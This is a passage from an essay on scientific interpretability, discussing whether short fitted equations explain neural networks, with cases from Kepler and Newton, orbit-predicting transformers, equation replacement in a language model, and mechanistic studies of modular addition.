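| Stored energy | no | no | yes |

What counts as basic varies by field. An engineer may take thermodynamics as given, while a statistical physicist derives it from the behaviour of particles. Rowan and Doostan grant that the physicist might find the stored-energy formula uninterpretable, because she would expect it to be derived from the behaviour of molecules. So interpretability in their sense depends on a person's training, much as opacity in Humphreys's sense is relative to a person.

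The allowance for empirical components is hard to apply evenly. Conservation of mass implies that the amount of pollutant in a stretch of river changes only through what flows in or out and what some process adds or removes there. The unknown term describes a removal, and Rowan and Doostan themselves call it an "exotic source term". A chemist could enter it in the mass balance as an empirical component, just as an engineer enters a stored-energy formula in a model of rubber. Rowan and Doostan would presumably reply that engineers know what sort of process stores energy in rubber, whereas nobody knows what removes the pollutant. That seems fair, but it makes the distinction depend on familiarity with the process, which is not part of the definition.

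### Kepler before Newton

Papers on symbolic regression often cite Kepler as their model, but Rowan and Doostan think his work better supports their own view. Kepler found that planets move in ellipses with the Sun at one focus, and that a line from the Sun to a planet sweeps out equal areas in equal times. His third law is $T^2 = a^3$, where $T$ is a planet's period in years and $a$ is its average distance from the Sun in units of the Earth's distance. For Mars, $a = 1.524$, which correctly gives a period of 1.88 years.

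Kepler could make that calculation, but he did not know why the law held. He could not have reasoned about gravitational force in the modern sense, because nobody had the concept yet. By Rowan and Doostan's definition, his laws became interpretable only when Newton derived them, about seventy years after Kepler published the third law.

For a circular orbit, the derivation takes one line. The Sun's pull on a planet of mass $m$ is $GMm/a^2$, where $M$ is the Sun's mass. Keeping the planet on its circle requires a force of $4\pi^2ma/T^2$. Setting these equal gives

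$$T^2 = \frac{4\pi^2}{GM}\,a^3.$$

Kepler's constant now has a meaning, since it depends on the mass of the central body. That explains why Jupiter's moons obey a law of the same form with a different constant.

Nobody can derive the most basic principles from anything more basic, so the definition makes them uninterpretable. Rowan and Doostan accept this and recall that Newton's contemporaries resisted gravity for a similar reason. Christiaan Huygens found the principle of attraction "absurd", and Leibniz tried to explain it with a fluid he called aether. Physicists later became familiar with force and stopped asking for an explanation. Under this definition, a revolutionary equation cannot be interpretable when someone discovers it. Interpretable equation discovery belongs to what the historian Thomas Kuhn called "normal science", the solving of well-defined problems within an accepted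 framework.

This is a problem for the definition. Nobody could derive Kepler's laws in 1619 or Newton's law of gravitation in 1687, yet Rowan and Doostan treat Kepler's laws as needing interpretation and Newton's law as interpreting other equations. They can defend the distinction by pointing out that gravity also accounts for tides and falling stones. They follow the philosopher Philip Kitcher, who held that good explanations describe as much of nature as possible with few laws. But in that case an equation can merit acceptance in science either because someone derives it or because it turns out to explain many other things.

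On the day of discovery, neither has happened, so under the definition a future law of nature counts the same as a statistical accident. Accidents are also likely to be common, since *From Observation to Insight* (2026) notes that many distinct equations can fit the same data. It adds that most successes in equation discovery have been rediscoveries of equations scientists already knew, where they could use an accepted theory to identify the right answer.

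### Why a short equation still helps

Rowan and Doostan think shortness has some use. They imagine two models of the same river, now without the unknown term. One is a short equation for the current and the spreading, and the other is a deep neural network that takes in the concentration and its derivatives. A reader who has never heard of these processes can interpret neither model. But the short equation might one day be derived from physical principles, whereas nobody expects such a derivation for a long chain of weighted sums and activation functions. Shortness made this possible for Kepler's laws, whose derivation became important evidence for Newton's mechanics.

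This advantage applies only to equations that someone might derive. Engineers normally measure the stored energy of rubber rather than derive it, so Rowan and Doostan doubt that shortening formulas for it achieves much.

In *From inverse problems to neural operators*, Rowan (2026) takes it as an empirical fact that the true equations of physical systems have few terms and a simple form, without one nonlinear function inside another. He argues that only models able to capture such equations can discover mechanisms and so make accurate predictions beyond their data. If he is right, a short equation is more likely to be correct as well as easier to derive. However, the evidence is less clear than it looks, because the equations in textbooks are the ones people managed to find and use. Rowan grants that convenience may explain some of their simplicity.

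### Using an equation without understanding the phenomenon

The philosopher Henk de Regt's account of scientific understanding helps explain how a specialist can be at ease with the pollutant equation and still not understand the pollution. In *Machine Learning Discoveries and Scientific Understanding in Particle Physics*, Boge and de Regt take two criteria from de Regt's 2017 book. The first is that scientists understand a phenomenon if and only if they have an explanation of it that rests on an intelligible theory, agrees with observation and is free of contradictions.

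The other criterion is a test of whether a theory is intelligible. A theory is intelligible to scientists if they can recognise its characteristic consequences qualitatively, without exact calculation. De Regt allows that a theory that fails this test may be intelligible in some other way. Whether a theory passes depends on the scientists' skills and background knowledge as well as on the theory.

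Both Coulomb's law and Kepler's third law pass the test when it is applied to single equations. A reader of Kepler's law can see that more distant planets take longer to orbit the Sun, and that they must move more slowly, because the period grows faster than the distance. But in 1619 there was no theory that could explain the orbits, so by de Regt's criterion for understanding phenomena, nobody understood them.

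De Regt also holds that scientists reach understanding through models that they have the skill to build from a theory. Rowan and Doostan's definition does not require this skill. Suppose a computer derived the mysterious pollutant term from quantum mechanics in a million steps that no one could follow. The term would meet their definition, but De Regt would probably deny that anyone understood the removal of the pollutant.

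### How a network learns and what it has learned

Boge separates two kinds of opacity in neural networks. People may not know how a network learns and functions. They may also not know what it has learned, meaning which information in the data drove the changes to its parameters. Boge and de Regt illustrate the difference with a 2018 particle physics experiment by Chang and colleagues.

Chang and colleagues trained a network to recognise simulated collisions that had produced a hypothetical new particle. Such a particle decays before it reaches the detector, but physicists can calculate its mass from the energy and momentum of the particles it decays into. They call the result the invariant mass. A new particle appears as a bump in a chart of how many collisions have each invariant mass.

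The researchers tested whether the network relied on the invariant mass by weighting each column of the chart by the inverse of its height, so that a column with 1,000 collisions counted as much as a column with 10. The bump disappeared, and the network could no longer pick out the new particle. It had evidently been using the invariant mass, although nobody had given it any information about masses.

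Only someone who already had the concept of invariant mass could have designed this experiment, and understanding an equation takes the same kind of prior knowledge. In suitable units, the square of the invariant mass is $E^2 - p^2$, where $E$ is the total energy and $p$ the total momentum. If symbolic distillation returned a formula containing $E^2 - p^2$, a physicist would recognize what the network had learned, while a reader without the concept would see only one square minus another. A short formula can therefore show which quantity a network computes, but the reader needs the relevant concept to understand what that quantity means.

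Kieval, in *Deep Neural Networks, Architectural Constraints, and Scientific Representation*, separates the problem of parameters that lack meaning from the problem of having too many. A linear model may have too many parameters for anyone to survey, but each one still measures how strongly a known feature affects the output. In a deep network, most weights correspond to nothing in the system scientists are studying.

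Kieval thinks theory can make up for some of this if scientists build it into a network before training. For example, AlphaFold2, a network that predicts the shapes of proteins, has to obey the triangle inequality. If one amino acid is 3 units from a second, and the second is 4 units from a third, the network cannot place the first and third more than 7 units apart. Constraints like this give scientists some reason to think that what the network learns matches the world, even if they cannot interpret it. An equation fitted to such a network can also benefit, as the force law that Lemos and colleagues extracted did.

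### Evidence in place of a derivation

Sullivan argues in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* that the main obstacle to understanding a phenomenon through a model is "link uncertainty", a lack of scientific evidence connecting the model to the phenomenon, rather than the model's complexity or opacity.

She begins with a highly transparent model, the economist Thomas Schelling's account of segregation. Two kinds of coin sit on a checkerboard, and a coin moves to the nearest free square if more than 70% of its neighbours are of the other kind. After enough moves the board is segregated, even though every coin would have tolerated being in a minority. Anyone can follow each step, but when Schelling published the model there was no evidence that such preferences caused segregation in real cities, so it showed only how segregation could arise. Many years later, surveys provided limited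 evidence that these preferences do play a part. The model then explained more, although it was no more transparent than before.

Sullivan then compares three neural networks that she considers equally opaque:

- One classifies photographs of moles as healthy or cancerous. Doctors already know a great deal about how a mole's appearance relates to cancer, so the network can add to their understanding.
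- Another predicts 78 medical conditions from patients' records. It did unexpectedly badly on uncomplicated diabetes, possibly because doctors test for diabetes at routine check-ups, so that having had the test indicates little. It may partly be tracking doctors' decisions and not disease.
- The last guesses sexual orientation from dating-site photographs. Its developers took its success as support for a theory about hormones before birth, but it also responded to grooming and to habits of posing. Sullivan concludes that it gives no understanding of the origins of sexual orientation.

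Since the three are equally opaque, she attributes the difference between them to evidence.

On her view, researchers should test the pollutant's unknown term in the laboratory. They could vary how steeply the concentration changes while holding the concentration itself fixed, and see whether the pollutant disappears faster. A school could assign study hours at random and see whether scores fall after ten hours. Each experiment would show whether the equation describes a real cause, even though it would not derive the equation from theory.

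*ERBench* (2026), a set of tests for equation-finding programs, also replaces derivation with evidence, though of a simpler kind. It holds that a model fitted in hindsight lacks explanatory potential, and that programs should be judged by how well their equations predict data outside the range of the fit. Kepler's third law does well by this standard. Uranus, which no one in Kepler's time knew was a planet, is 19.2 times as far from the Sun as the Earth is, and the law correctly gives it a period of 84 years. Rowan and Doostan refuse to equate interpretability with this kind of success, because past success does not guarantee that a model will keep working. But that applies to derived equations too, since scientists trust the basic principles behind them because those principles have worked before.

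Prediction and explanation do come apart, though. The evidence for Kepler's laws was good long before anyone could say why planets obeyed them.

### What explanatory understanding requires

Beisbart, in *Digging deeper with deep learning* (2025), combines several philosophers' accounts into a list of conditions for understanding why something is the case. A person must:

1. have an explanation, which he treats as an argument leading to the fact in question. It must leave out irrelevant information and contain something that makes it explanatory, such as a law, a cause, a mechanism or a pattern that unifies many cases;
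2. have an explanation that is correct, at least in central respects;
3. accept it;
4. be able to work with it, for instance to infer what would have happened in slightly different circumstances;
5. have good reason to accept it.

Someone who only trains a network and reads off its predictions usually does not know whether the network contains an explanation. Even if it does, networks are so complicated that the person probably could not use the explanation.

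A short fitted equation removes that last obstacle, because a reader can change an input and see how the output changes, but it does not guarantee the first condition. Beisbart describes the equation that Lemos and colleagues extracted from planetary orbits as a case of "explanation in, explanation out". The researchers could tell that their network contained an explanation because they had built most of Newton's framework into it.

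Beisbart therefore disagrees with Sullivan about what is missing. Strong evidence may show only that a model tracks correlations accurately, in which case its users would still lack an explanation. That criticism is less damaging if the evidence concerns causes, as in the experiments on steepness and study hours. Beisbart also finds it unclear how much Sullivan's definition covers. He grants that a person without an explanation can still grasp how parts of a subject are connected, which he counts as a different kind of understanding. Someone who has the pollutant equation plausibly has that kind.

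An unexplained equation can meet his conditions more easily than Rowan and Doostan's definition. Asked why Mars takes 1.88 years to orbit the Sun, Kepler could have answered that Mars is 1.524 times as far from the Sun as the Earth is, and that $T^2 = a^3$. This answer is an argument that contains a law, and Kepler had good reason to accept it and could use it for other planets. If citing a law is enough for an explanation, as some philosophers hold, Kepler understood why Mars has that period, though not why the law is true. If an explanation must describe a mechanism, he did not understand why Mars has that period or why the law is true. A fitted equation can therefore explain particular cases before anyone can explain the equation, provided that it is a law and not an accidental regularity.

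### Fields without basic principles

Many of the models that people worry about predict things for which there are no basic principles. Rudin's three-rule model for predicting new arrests is an example. Nobody could derive its rules from anything like conservation of energy, so by Rowan and Doostan's definition they are uninterpretable. That is an odd result, because a judge can check every step of the model.

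They can reasonably answer that they never meant the definition for courts. They limit it to the physical sciences and note that people who want interpretable models elsewhere are usually concerned with safety, fairness or trust. The definition might extend further if each field chose its own basic principles. A pharmacologist, for example, could derive the right dose for patients who lack an enzyme from how quickly their bodies clear the drug. It is harder to say what the basic principles of studying or reoffending would be, and if any accepted generalisation counted as one, the definition would exclude very little. Sullivan's demand for evidence suits these fields better, because people can test for causes without a fundamental theory.

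### Opacity of the model or ignorance about the world

A more serious worry is that the definition is about something other than opacity. The exam equation is not inference-opaque, since anyone can see why it predicts a lower score after fifteen hours than after ten. But nobody knows why students' scores follow that pattern, if they do.

A model can also satisfy the definition and still be inference-opaque. Rowan and Doostan say the stored-energy formula would remain interpretable if someone wrote it as any kind of full neural network. Engineers would know what the network's output stood for and where it belonged in their theory, but they might still be unable to say why it assigned more energy to one deformation than to another. Since a model can also fail the definition and be perfectly clear, asking for a derivation cannot settle whether translating a network into an equation reduces its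 inference-opacity.

Beisbart uses a weather simulation to distinguish the two problems. The simulation may involve too many steps for anyone to follow, which makes it opaque in Humphreys's sense. But its programmers started from the Navier–Stokes equations, the laws of fluid motion, so scientists know that it contains an explanation of the weather. They don't know that a network trained only on past weather contains one, however accurate its forecasts are.

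Still, ignorance about the world can make a model opaque. To say what a network has learned, people need words for the things it responds to. If physicists had never thought of invariant mass, they could have inspected every weight in Chang and colleagues' network, or read a short formula for its output, without being able to say what it was detecting. When a network detects something scientists haven't yet identified, understanding the model and understanding the world may be the same task.

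## Whether a fitted equation matches the network it was fitted to

People who call short equations transparent and people who say such equations hide the opacity disagree first about how closely the equations match the networks. Before Lemos and colleagues recovered Newton's law of gravitation, they had built much of Newton's framework into their network. Two later experiments fitted equations to general-purpose networks without that built-in framework, one trained on planetary orbits and the other on text.

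### A transformer that predicts orbits

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on ten million simulated solar systems. Each had a star and up to ten planets that moved by Newton's laws. The network received only positions, a week or six months apart, and learned to predict the next ones. It predicted them very well, even for solar systems outside its training data. For predictions one step ahead, its average squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from assuming that every planet stays where it is.

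Good predictions do not show that the network had learned about gravity, since Kepler could predict orbits without the modern concept of force. Vafa and colleagues therefore used *fine-tuning*, which means training a finished network a little further on a new task:

1. They fine-tuned the network to output the strength of the force between a planet and its star. The data came from 9,000 systems with one planet each, plus two moments from each of 1,000 test systems.
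2. The fine-tuned network predicted the force at other moments in the test systems. The researchers kept the moments most like those in the training data, which made the task easier.
3. They drew 1,000 of these predictions at random and ran PySR on them, giving it the true mass of the planet ($m_1$), the true mass of the star ($m_2$) and the distance between them ($r$). It could build formulas of up to 20 nodes from addition, multiplication, reciprocals, sines, cosines and exponentials.
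4. They kept the best-scoring formula from three searches, and repeated steps 3 and 4 for five random samples, which they call galaxies.

The table gives the results, leaving out constant factors.

| | Force law |
|---|---|
| Newton | $\dfrac{m_1m_2}{r^2}$ |
| Sample 1 | $\left(\sin\dfrac{1}{\sin(r-0.24)}+1.45\right)\cdot\dfrac{1}{1/r+m_2}$ |
| Sample 2 | $\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$ |
| Sample 3 | $\cos\left(\sin\dfrac{0.48}{m_1}\right)$ |
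| Sample 4 | $\sin\left(r+8569.2+\dfrac{1}{m_1}\right)$ |
| Sample 5 | $\cos(\cos(e^{m_2}))$ |

None of the five equations resembles Newton's law. In the first, the planet's mass is missing and a heavier star pulls less strongly. The force also grows with distance, apart from the oscillation that the sine terms add.

Vafa and colleagues checked that the search could have found the right law by running it on a simple program that had access to the true masses, positions and velocities. The program estimated each force from the two most similar moments it had already seen. The search recovered Newton's law from the program's predictions in all five samples.

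They trained a second transformer on simpler systems of two bodies with similar masses. This time the search returned $m_1/e^r$, a force that at least falls with distance, but much too fast. If $r$ is in astronomical units, moving a planet from 10 units to 20 makes this force about 22,000 times weaker, but Newton's only four times weaker.

In a smaller test, the researchers used three large language models that they could not fine-tune. They gave each model the coordinates of a planet at 450 moments, with the force at ten of them, and asked for the remaining forces. The prompt said that a planet was orbiting the sun but not that the numbers to predict were forces. An early version of *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) lists the formulas that the search found in the answers for five solar systems. The search found $m_1$ for both OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and $1/(m_2-0.50)$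 for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.

Masses do not change during an orbit, so these formulas give a single force for each solar system, however near or far the planet is. The models may still have used distance, because the search pooled all five systems, and a formula can fit pooled data fairly well if it captures only the differences between systems. All three models date from 2025, so newer ones might do better.

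### Two readings of the wrong laws

Vafa and colleagues conclude that the transformer has no single law of gravitation and relies on piecemeal rules of thumb. Some of their evidence involves no fitted equations. The force arrows the network predicted for our solar system were visibly wrong. They also fine-tuned the network on 100 small datasets whose outputs depended in a simple way on masses, positions and velocities. A network that had learned Newtonian mechanics should give similar outputs for two systems in nearly the same state. This one often gave different outputs for such systems, and similar outputs for systems in very different states.

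Networks trained on the board game Othello had a related weakness. When the researchers had one reconstruct the board, it often misplaced pieces but still got the set of legal moves right. It apparently encoded little more about the board than it needed to predict the next move.

On another reading, no short formula describes the network's predictions. PySR always returns a formula, even if no short one fits, and the list of laws does not include how closely each one matches the predictions. The simulated planets had at most a thousandth of the Sun's mass. If the search received masses in solar masses, $\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$ varies by less than one part in 100,000 across all the planets, so the law for sample 2 is effectively a constant. The law for sample 4 instead varies so quickly with mass that it gives nearly arbitrary forces for planets of similar mass. Making the heaviest planet a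 tenth lighter takes the formula's sine through more than 17 full cycles.

The differences between the five laws also do not support Vafa and colleagues' suggestion that the network behaves as if it had a different law for each sample. All five samples were drawn at random from the same fine-tuned network's test predictions. Even if the network used one rule for some solar systems and another rule for others, each sample would contain roughly the same mixture, so the formulas must differ because of chance in the samples and in the search.

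Both readings are partly right. The search failed to find Newton's law in the fine-tuned network's forces, which is good evidence that they do not follow it, since the same search found the law when the predictions came from the true state. But the formulas it found instead do not describe what the network does. The successful control is not evidence for them, because it shows only that the search works when a short law exists.

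### Changing the test and changing the network

Two studies from February 2026 question whether the original network had learned as little about gravity as it appeared to. In *The Observer Effect in World Models*, Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) suspect that fine-tuning made the result misleading. Fine-tuning changes the network's parameters, so an equation fitted afterwards describes a different network from the one that predicted the orbits.

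They repeated the orbit experiment and compared fine-tuning with a *linear probe*, which leaves the network unchanged and fits a weighted sum of the activity in one layer to the true force. They then tested each method on 50 sets of orbits outside the range of the training data.

| Method | Average error | Correlation with true force |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum of the raw inputs, without the network | 65% | 0.45 |
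| Weighted sum of activity in the unchanged network | 25% | 0.91 |
| Fine-tuning of the last layer only | 45% | 0.65 |
| Fine-tuning of the whole network | 82% | 0.05 |

So the network contained usable information about forces, and fine-tuning destroyed much of it. In the layers that changed most, information about speed and distance became harder to read, while information about mass survived. Internò and colleagues attribute the loss to the fine-tuning data, in which every star had the same mass, so the network could lose information about other cases without performing worse on that data. But Vafa and colleagues say they drew star masses between 0.5 and 5 times the Sun's. If both descriptions are accurate, the explanation may fit the replication better than the original experiment.

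Symbolic regression on the probe's output gave

$$F \approx P(r, m_2) + \frac{1}{r^2},$$

where $P$ is a leftover expression that the researchers treat as noise. The second term has Newton's dependence on distance, which is a clear improvement. It is still not Newton's law, in which doubling the star's mass doubles the force at every distance. Here the $1/r^2$ term contains no mass at all.

A probe can also find information that the network never uses. Vafa and colleagues had objected to probes in general because, when several quantities are readable from a network's activity, a probe cannot show which of them the network relies on. Fine-tuning has a similar fault because it can add knowledge as well as remove it. In Internò and colleagues' simulation of an exploding star, the networks predicted badly, and a probe of the best one missed the energy by 140%. Fine-tuning reduced the error to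 18%, apparently by teaching the network the answer.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, changed the network instead of the test. They first found a flaw in how the original transformer represented space. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and started every bin with unrelated random numbers, so the network had to learn which bins were neighbours. It learned this only roughly, as a weighted sum of its numbers for each bin accounted for at most 86% of the variance in the true coordinates. A network that represents positions inaccurately will have trouble computing distances and the forces that depend on them.

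Liu and colleagues then trained transformers on ordinary continuous coordinates. They added noise to the past positions during training, so that the networks learned to recover from their own small errors. Finally, they varied how many past positions a network could use. Newtonian mechanics needs only two. If $\vec r_t$ is the planet's position at step $t$, $\Delta t$ the time between steps and $\vec a_t$ the acceleration, then

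$$\vec r_{t+1} \approx 2\vec r_t - \vec r_{t-1} + \vec a_t\,(\Delta t)^2.$$

A network that receives only the last two positions has every term in this equation except the acceleration, so it must compute it. A network that receives 100 positions can fit an ellipse to the orbit and predict the next position from that curve. The next table gives the share of variance that a linear probe explained in each case.

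| Past positions available | Force | Shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

The choice of architecture therefore changed what the networks learned. The network with 100 positions resembled Kepler's account more than Newton's, and it also made the more accurate predictions.

This suggests another explanation for the strange force laws. A network may follow a compact rule in variables left out of the search, such as the axes of an ellipse. Even then, a search limited to masses and distance could return a meaningless equation. Liu and colleagues did not show that this happened in the original transformer. They also fitted no equations to their own networks. Because all their planets orbited the same central mass, they tested how force depends on distance but not on mass.

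### Replacing parts of a language model

The language model in which Tan and colleagues replaced small parts with equations allows a more direct test. A user of their software, SymTorch, picks a part of a network, such as one layer. The software wraps that part in code that records its inputs and outputs while the network processes sample data. PySR then looks for a separate equation for each output number. Once the user has chosen equations from the trade-off curves, the software runs them in place of the original part.

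The language model was Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which has 28 layers. Each layer contains a block that takes in 1,536 numbers, expands them to 8,960 and returns 1,536. Symbolic regression does not work with that many variables, so the researchers compressed the data with *principal component analysis*, a method that finds the directions in which data vary most. They kept 32 directions for each block's inputs and 8 for its outputs. For each block, they then fitted eight equations, each with up to 32 variables, to 6,000 randomly chosen samples.

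The researchers measured the damage by *perplexity*, which indicates how uncertain a model is about the next piece of text. A model with a perplexity of 10 is as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely options. The original model scored 10.79, and the table shows how much each change added. For comparison, the researchers also ran the original blocks on the compressed data and, separately, skipped the blocks altogether.

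| Blocks affected | Equations | Original blocks, compressed data | Blocks skipped | Speed gained with equations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.57 | 2.4% |
| 3 | 1.65 | 1.65 | 2.25 | 7.4% |
| 5 | 3.42 | 4.27 | 4.56 | 12.6% |
| 7 | 6.38 | 10.06 | 9.26 | 18.7% |
| 10 | 19.72 | 58.73 | 40.82 | 28.8% |

Replacing blocks with the equations always harms text prediction less than skipping them, so the equations capture something about the blocks, but with one block the difference is small. Skipping it worsens prediction by 0.57 and replacing it worsens prediction by 0.44, so the equations preserve only about a fifth of what the block contributed. With seven blocks they preserve a little under a third. Skipping is also slightly faster than using the equations.

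Replacing up to three blocks with equations does about as much harm as running the original blocks on compressed data, which supports Tan and colleagues' view that the compression causes most of the damage. When seven blocks are replaced, the equations do much less harm than the original blocks do on compressed data. The equations may come closer to what the blocks would have done with uncompressed data, or their mistakes may just be less harmful. Perplexity doesn't show which, because it measures how well the altered model predicts text, not how closely the equations match the blocks.

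The equations also fail much more in some layers than in others. When the researchers replaced one block at a time, most replacements raised perplexity by 0.4 to 1.3. In the second layer, compression alone raised it by 4.8, but the equations raised it by 1,982. The researchers replaced the least damaging blocks first, so the models in the table do not include a replacement in this layer.

### Readable equations in unreadable variables

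Even if the equations had matched the blocks perfectly, few people could have learned much from them. Each variable is a weighted sum of 1,536 numbers inside the network, and principal component analysis chooses the weights by how much the data vary, regardless of what the data mean. A reader might see that output component 2 rises with the square of input component 5 without knowing what the block does with a sentence.

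The equations also depend on 61,440 weights that define the 40 components. The original block has roughly 41 million weights, but 61,440 is still far more than anyone can read. The opacity that comes from size has mostly moved from the formulas to the definitions of their symbols. Tan and colleagues used these equations to save time and memory and did not claim to have explained the blocks. Offering the equations as an explanation would hide the opacity in the way critics describe.

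The same problem can arise in physics. In Tan and colleagues' test on the Lorenz system, the fitted equations differed from the textbook ones, partly because the network had mixed the original variables and partly because it had not learned the motion exactly. The researchers could undo the mixing well enough to recognise the two-lobed shape of the trajectories, but only because they knew what shape to expect.

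### What a good test of fidelity needs

A test of fidelity has to compare the equation with the network. Internò and colleagues were right to run their formulas on orbits outside the range of the training data, but they compared the results with the true forces, which tests whether the formulas are physically correct. A formula can pass that test by being right where the network is wrong, as the dark-matter equation was on the densest halos. To measure fidelity, they would have had to compare the formula's forces with the probe's on the same orbits.

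The test inputs should extend beyond the range used to fit the equation, unless whoever offers the equation limits it to a stated range. In that case, users need a way to tell when an input falls outside it.

An average residual is not enough, as the dosing example showed. Another of Tan and colleagues' experiments provides a real case, with perfectly readable variables. They asked a small language model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, to multiply three-digit numbers, and fitted an equation to its answers. The best-scoring one was

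$$x_0x_1 + \frac{x_1}{1.66 - 31.3\sin x_0}.$$

Tan and colleagues interpret such extra terms as systematic errors in the model's arithmetic. But the equation's denominator is very close to zero when $x_0$ is 132. With the constants as printed, the equation gives about −105,500 for 132 × 200, where the correct answer is 26,400. Testing the model on 132 × 200 would show whether it makes such an error or whether the error comes from the search. The plain product $x_0x_1$ was also among the candidates, but the scoring rule did not select it.

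A small residual can matter too. *Physical Laws without Physics Loss?* (2026) studies video models that generate scenes of swinging objects. It counts a law as learned if the generated motion obeys it in unseen cases, whatever form the law takes inside the model. One model learned a nonlinear law whose terms made up only 0.74% of the squared displacement in its training data. An equation without those terms could have a very small average error and still miss the nonlinear law.

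Repeating the fit shows how much of an equation depends on chance. Vafa and colleagues ran three searches per sample but reported only the best result. If searches on the same sample give different equations, the search is unstable. If they give the same equation within each sample but different ones across samples, the samples are probably too small or too varied for a single short equation. In either case, comparing the equations' outputs is better than comparing their symbols, since $\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$ and a constant look different but give almost the same forces.

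Researchers also need a poor result for comparison. The language-model experiment got one by skipping the blocks, and a constant force would provide one for the orbits. Running PySR on shuffled data, with each predicted force assigned to the wrong planet, would show what kind of "law" it returns when there is none to find.

A plausible term in a fitted equation is not evidence that the equation matches the network if the search was unlikely to return an implausible one. Internò and colleagues obtained the formula $1.45P + 0.42\rho v_r^2$ for internal energy in a simulated giant star, where $P$ is pressure, $\rho$ is density and $v_r$ is the speed of gas towards or away from the centre. They defend the second term because it has the right units, but their search heavily penalised formulas with inconsistent units, so the term was unlikely to fail this check. The term also has the form of kinetic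 energy, which internal energy does not include.

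## Whether mathematics can describe the procedure inside a network

Suppose a network has learned to add on a clock with 113 hours. Its answers match the equation $c = (a+b) \bmod 113$ on almost every input, where $c$ is the remainder after dividing $a+b$ by 113. The equation is short and easy to read, but it doesn't show how the network gets its answers. The same is true of the equations that Tan and colleagues put in place of parts of a language model.

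Researchers in *mechanistic interpretability* try to recover the steps a network carries out from its weights and internal activity. Their most complete descriptions are of small networks that do arithmetic.

### Adding by rotating

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a small transformer on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums on the 113-hour clock. For each sum, the network gives every possible answer a score and picks the answer with the highest one. On their account, it places each number on a circle and adds two numbers by adding their angles:

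1. It turns the inputs into $\cos(wa)$, $\sin(wa)$, $\cos(wb)$ and $\sin(wb)$. Here $w = 2\pi k/113$, and the whole number $k$, the *frequency*, sets how far round the circle each unit moves.
2. It combines these with two identities from school trigonometry:

$$\cos(w(a+b)) = \cos(wa)\cos(wb) - \sin(wa)\sin(wb)$$
$$\sin(w(a+b)) = \sin(wa)\cos(wb) + \cos(wa)\sin(wb)$$

3. It gives each candidate answer $c$ the score $\cos(w(a+b-c))$, which reaches its maximum of 1 when $c$ is right.
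4. It does this at several frequencies and adds the scores.

The calculation can be done by hand for an ordinary 12-hour clock, where 10 + 4 should give 2. At frequency 1, each hour is 30°, so 10 is at 300°, with cosine 0.5 and sine −0.87, and 4 is at 120°, with cosine −0.5 and sine 0.87. The first identity gives −0.25 + 0.75 = 0.5, and the second gives 0.43 + 0.43, about 0.87. These are the cosine and sine of 60°, which is 2 o'clock.

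With one wave, the right answer only narrowly beats its neighbours. A second wave, at frequency 5, moves 150° per hour and separates them:

| Candidate answer | Score at frequency 1 | Score at frequency 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 or 3 | 0.87 | −0.87 | 0 |
| 12 or 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 11 or 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 or 6 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −1 |
| 9 or 7 | −0.87 | 0.87 | 0 |
| 8 | −1 | −1 | −2 |

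The waves all peak together only at 2. With a single wave on a 113-hour clock, the right answer would score just 0.0015 higher than the runner-up, so the extra frequencies matter much more there.

### Evidence from inside the network

The numbers with which the network encodes its inputs turned out to form regular waves at only six frequencies, and later layers made real use of five of them. At frequency 14, Nanda and colleagues found that the hidden units jointly compute

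$$44.6\cos(wa)\cos(wb) - 43.6\sin(wa)\sin(wb).$$

The first identity requires the two coefficients to be equal and opposite, and they nearly are. Across the five frequencies, the identities account for 93% to 98% of the variance in the relevant activity. At the output, five waves with five fitted weights account for 95% of the variance in more than 1.4 million scores. Because this last result is only an equation fitted to the scores, the evidence about the procedure comes from the hidden units.

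The researchers also removed or replaced parts of the network and measured its *loss*, the error that training reduces. It started at 0.00000024.

- When they removed the ten directions of hidden activity that carry the sines and cosines of the five frequencies, the loss rose to 5.27. Rating all 113 answers as equally likely would give 4.73.
- When they kept only those ten directions, the loss halved.
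- When they replaced 433 of the 512 hidden units with short formulas in sines and cosines, the loss rose by 3% and accuracy did not change.

The first result is strong evidence that the network depends on these waves. The second is harder to interpret. Nanda and colleagues treat the improvement as support for their account, but it shows that the described procedure does the task better than the network. As with the dark-matter formula, doing better is different from matching the network. The formulas fit the remaining 79 hidden units less well, and 5% of the variance in the scores is unexplained.

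Knowing the steps also helped with training-opacity. The network memorised its training sums early but failed on new ones until, after about 10,000 passes through the data, it suddenly got them right. Researchers call this delayed success *grokking*. Nanda and colleagues measured how well the network did with the five frequencies alone and found that the rotation procedure had been forming gradually for thousands of passes before the jump. They could not have predicted the jump, though, because they needed the finished network to identify which frequencies to track. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, says that researchers have demonstrated measures of this kind most completely for grokking.

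Later work explains where the waves come from. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) derives them from the statistics of the training data, which have a circular symmetry that lets each frequency develop almost independently. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows in a simplified setting that frequencies compete within each hidden unit. The winner tends to be one that was already large and well aligned between the unit's input and output in the random starting weights, so someone who knew those weights could often predict it.

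### A second procedure for the same sums

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained two similar transformers to add on a 59-hour clock. One had ordinary attention, the part of a transformer that sets how much each input contributes. The other always weighted its inputs equally. They concluded that the first used the procedure above, which they named the Clock, and the second used a different one, the Pizza.

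The Pizza also starts by placing both numbers on a circle, but then it takes the point halfway between them. All pairs with the same sum have their midpoints on one line through the centre, so the midpoint's direction reveals the answer. The scores are

$$\left|\cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\right|\cos(w(a+b-c)),$$

which is the Clock's score times a factor that depends on how far apart the inputs are. The Clock has to multiply its inputs together. The Pizza needs only an absolute value, which two ReLU units can supply.

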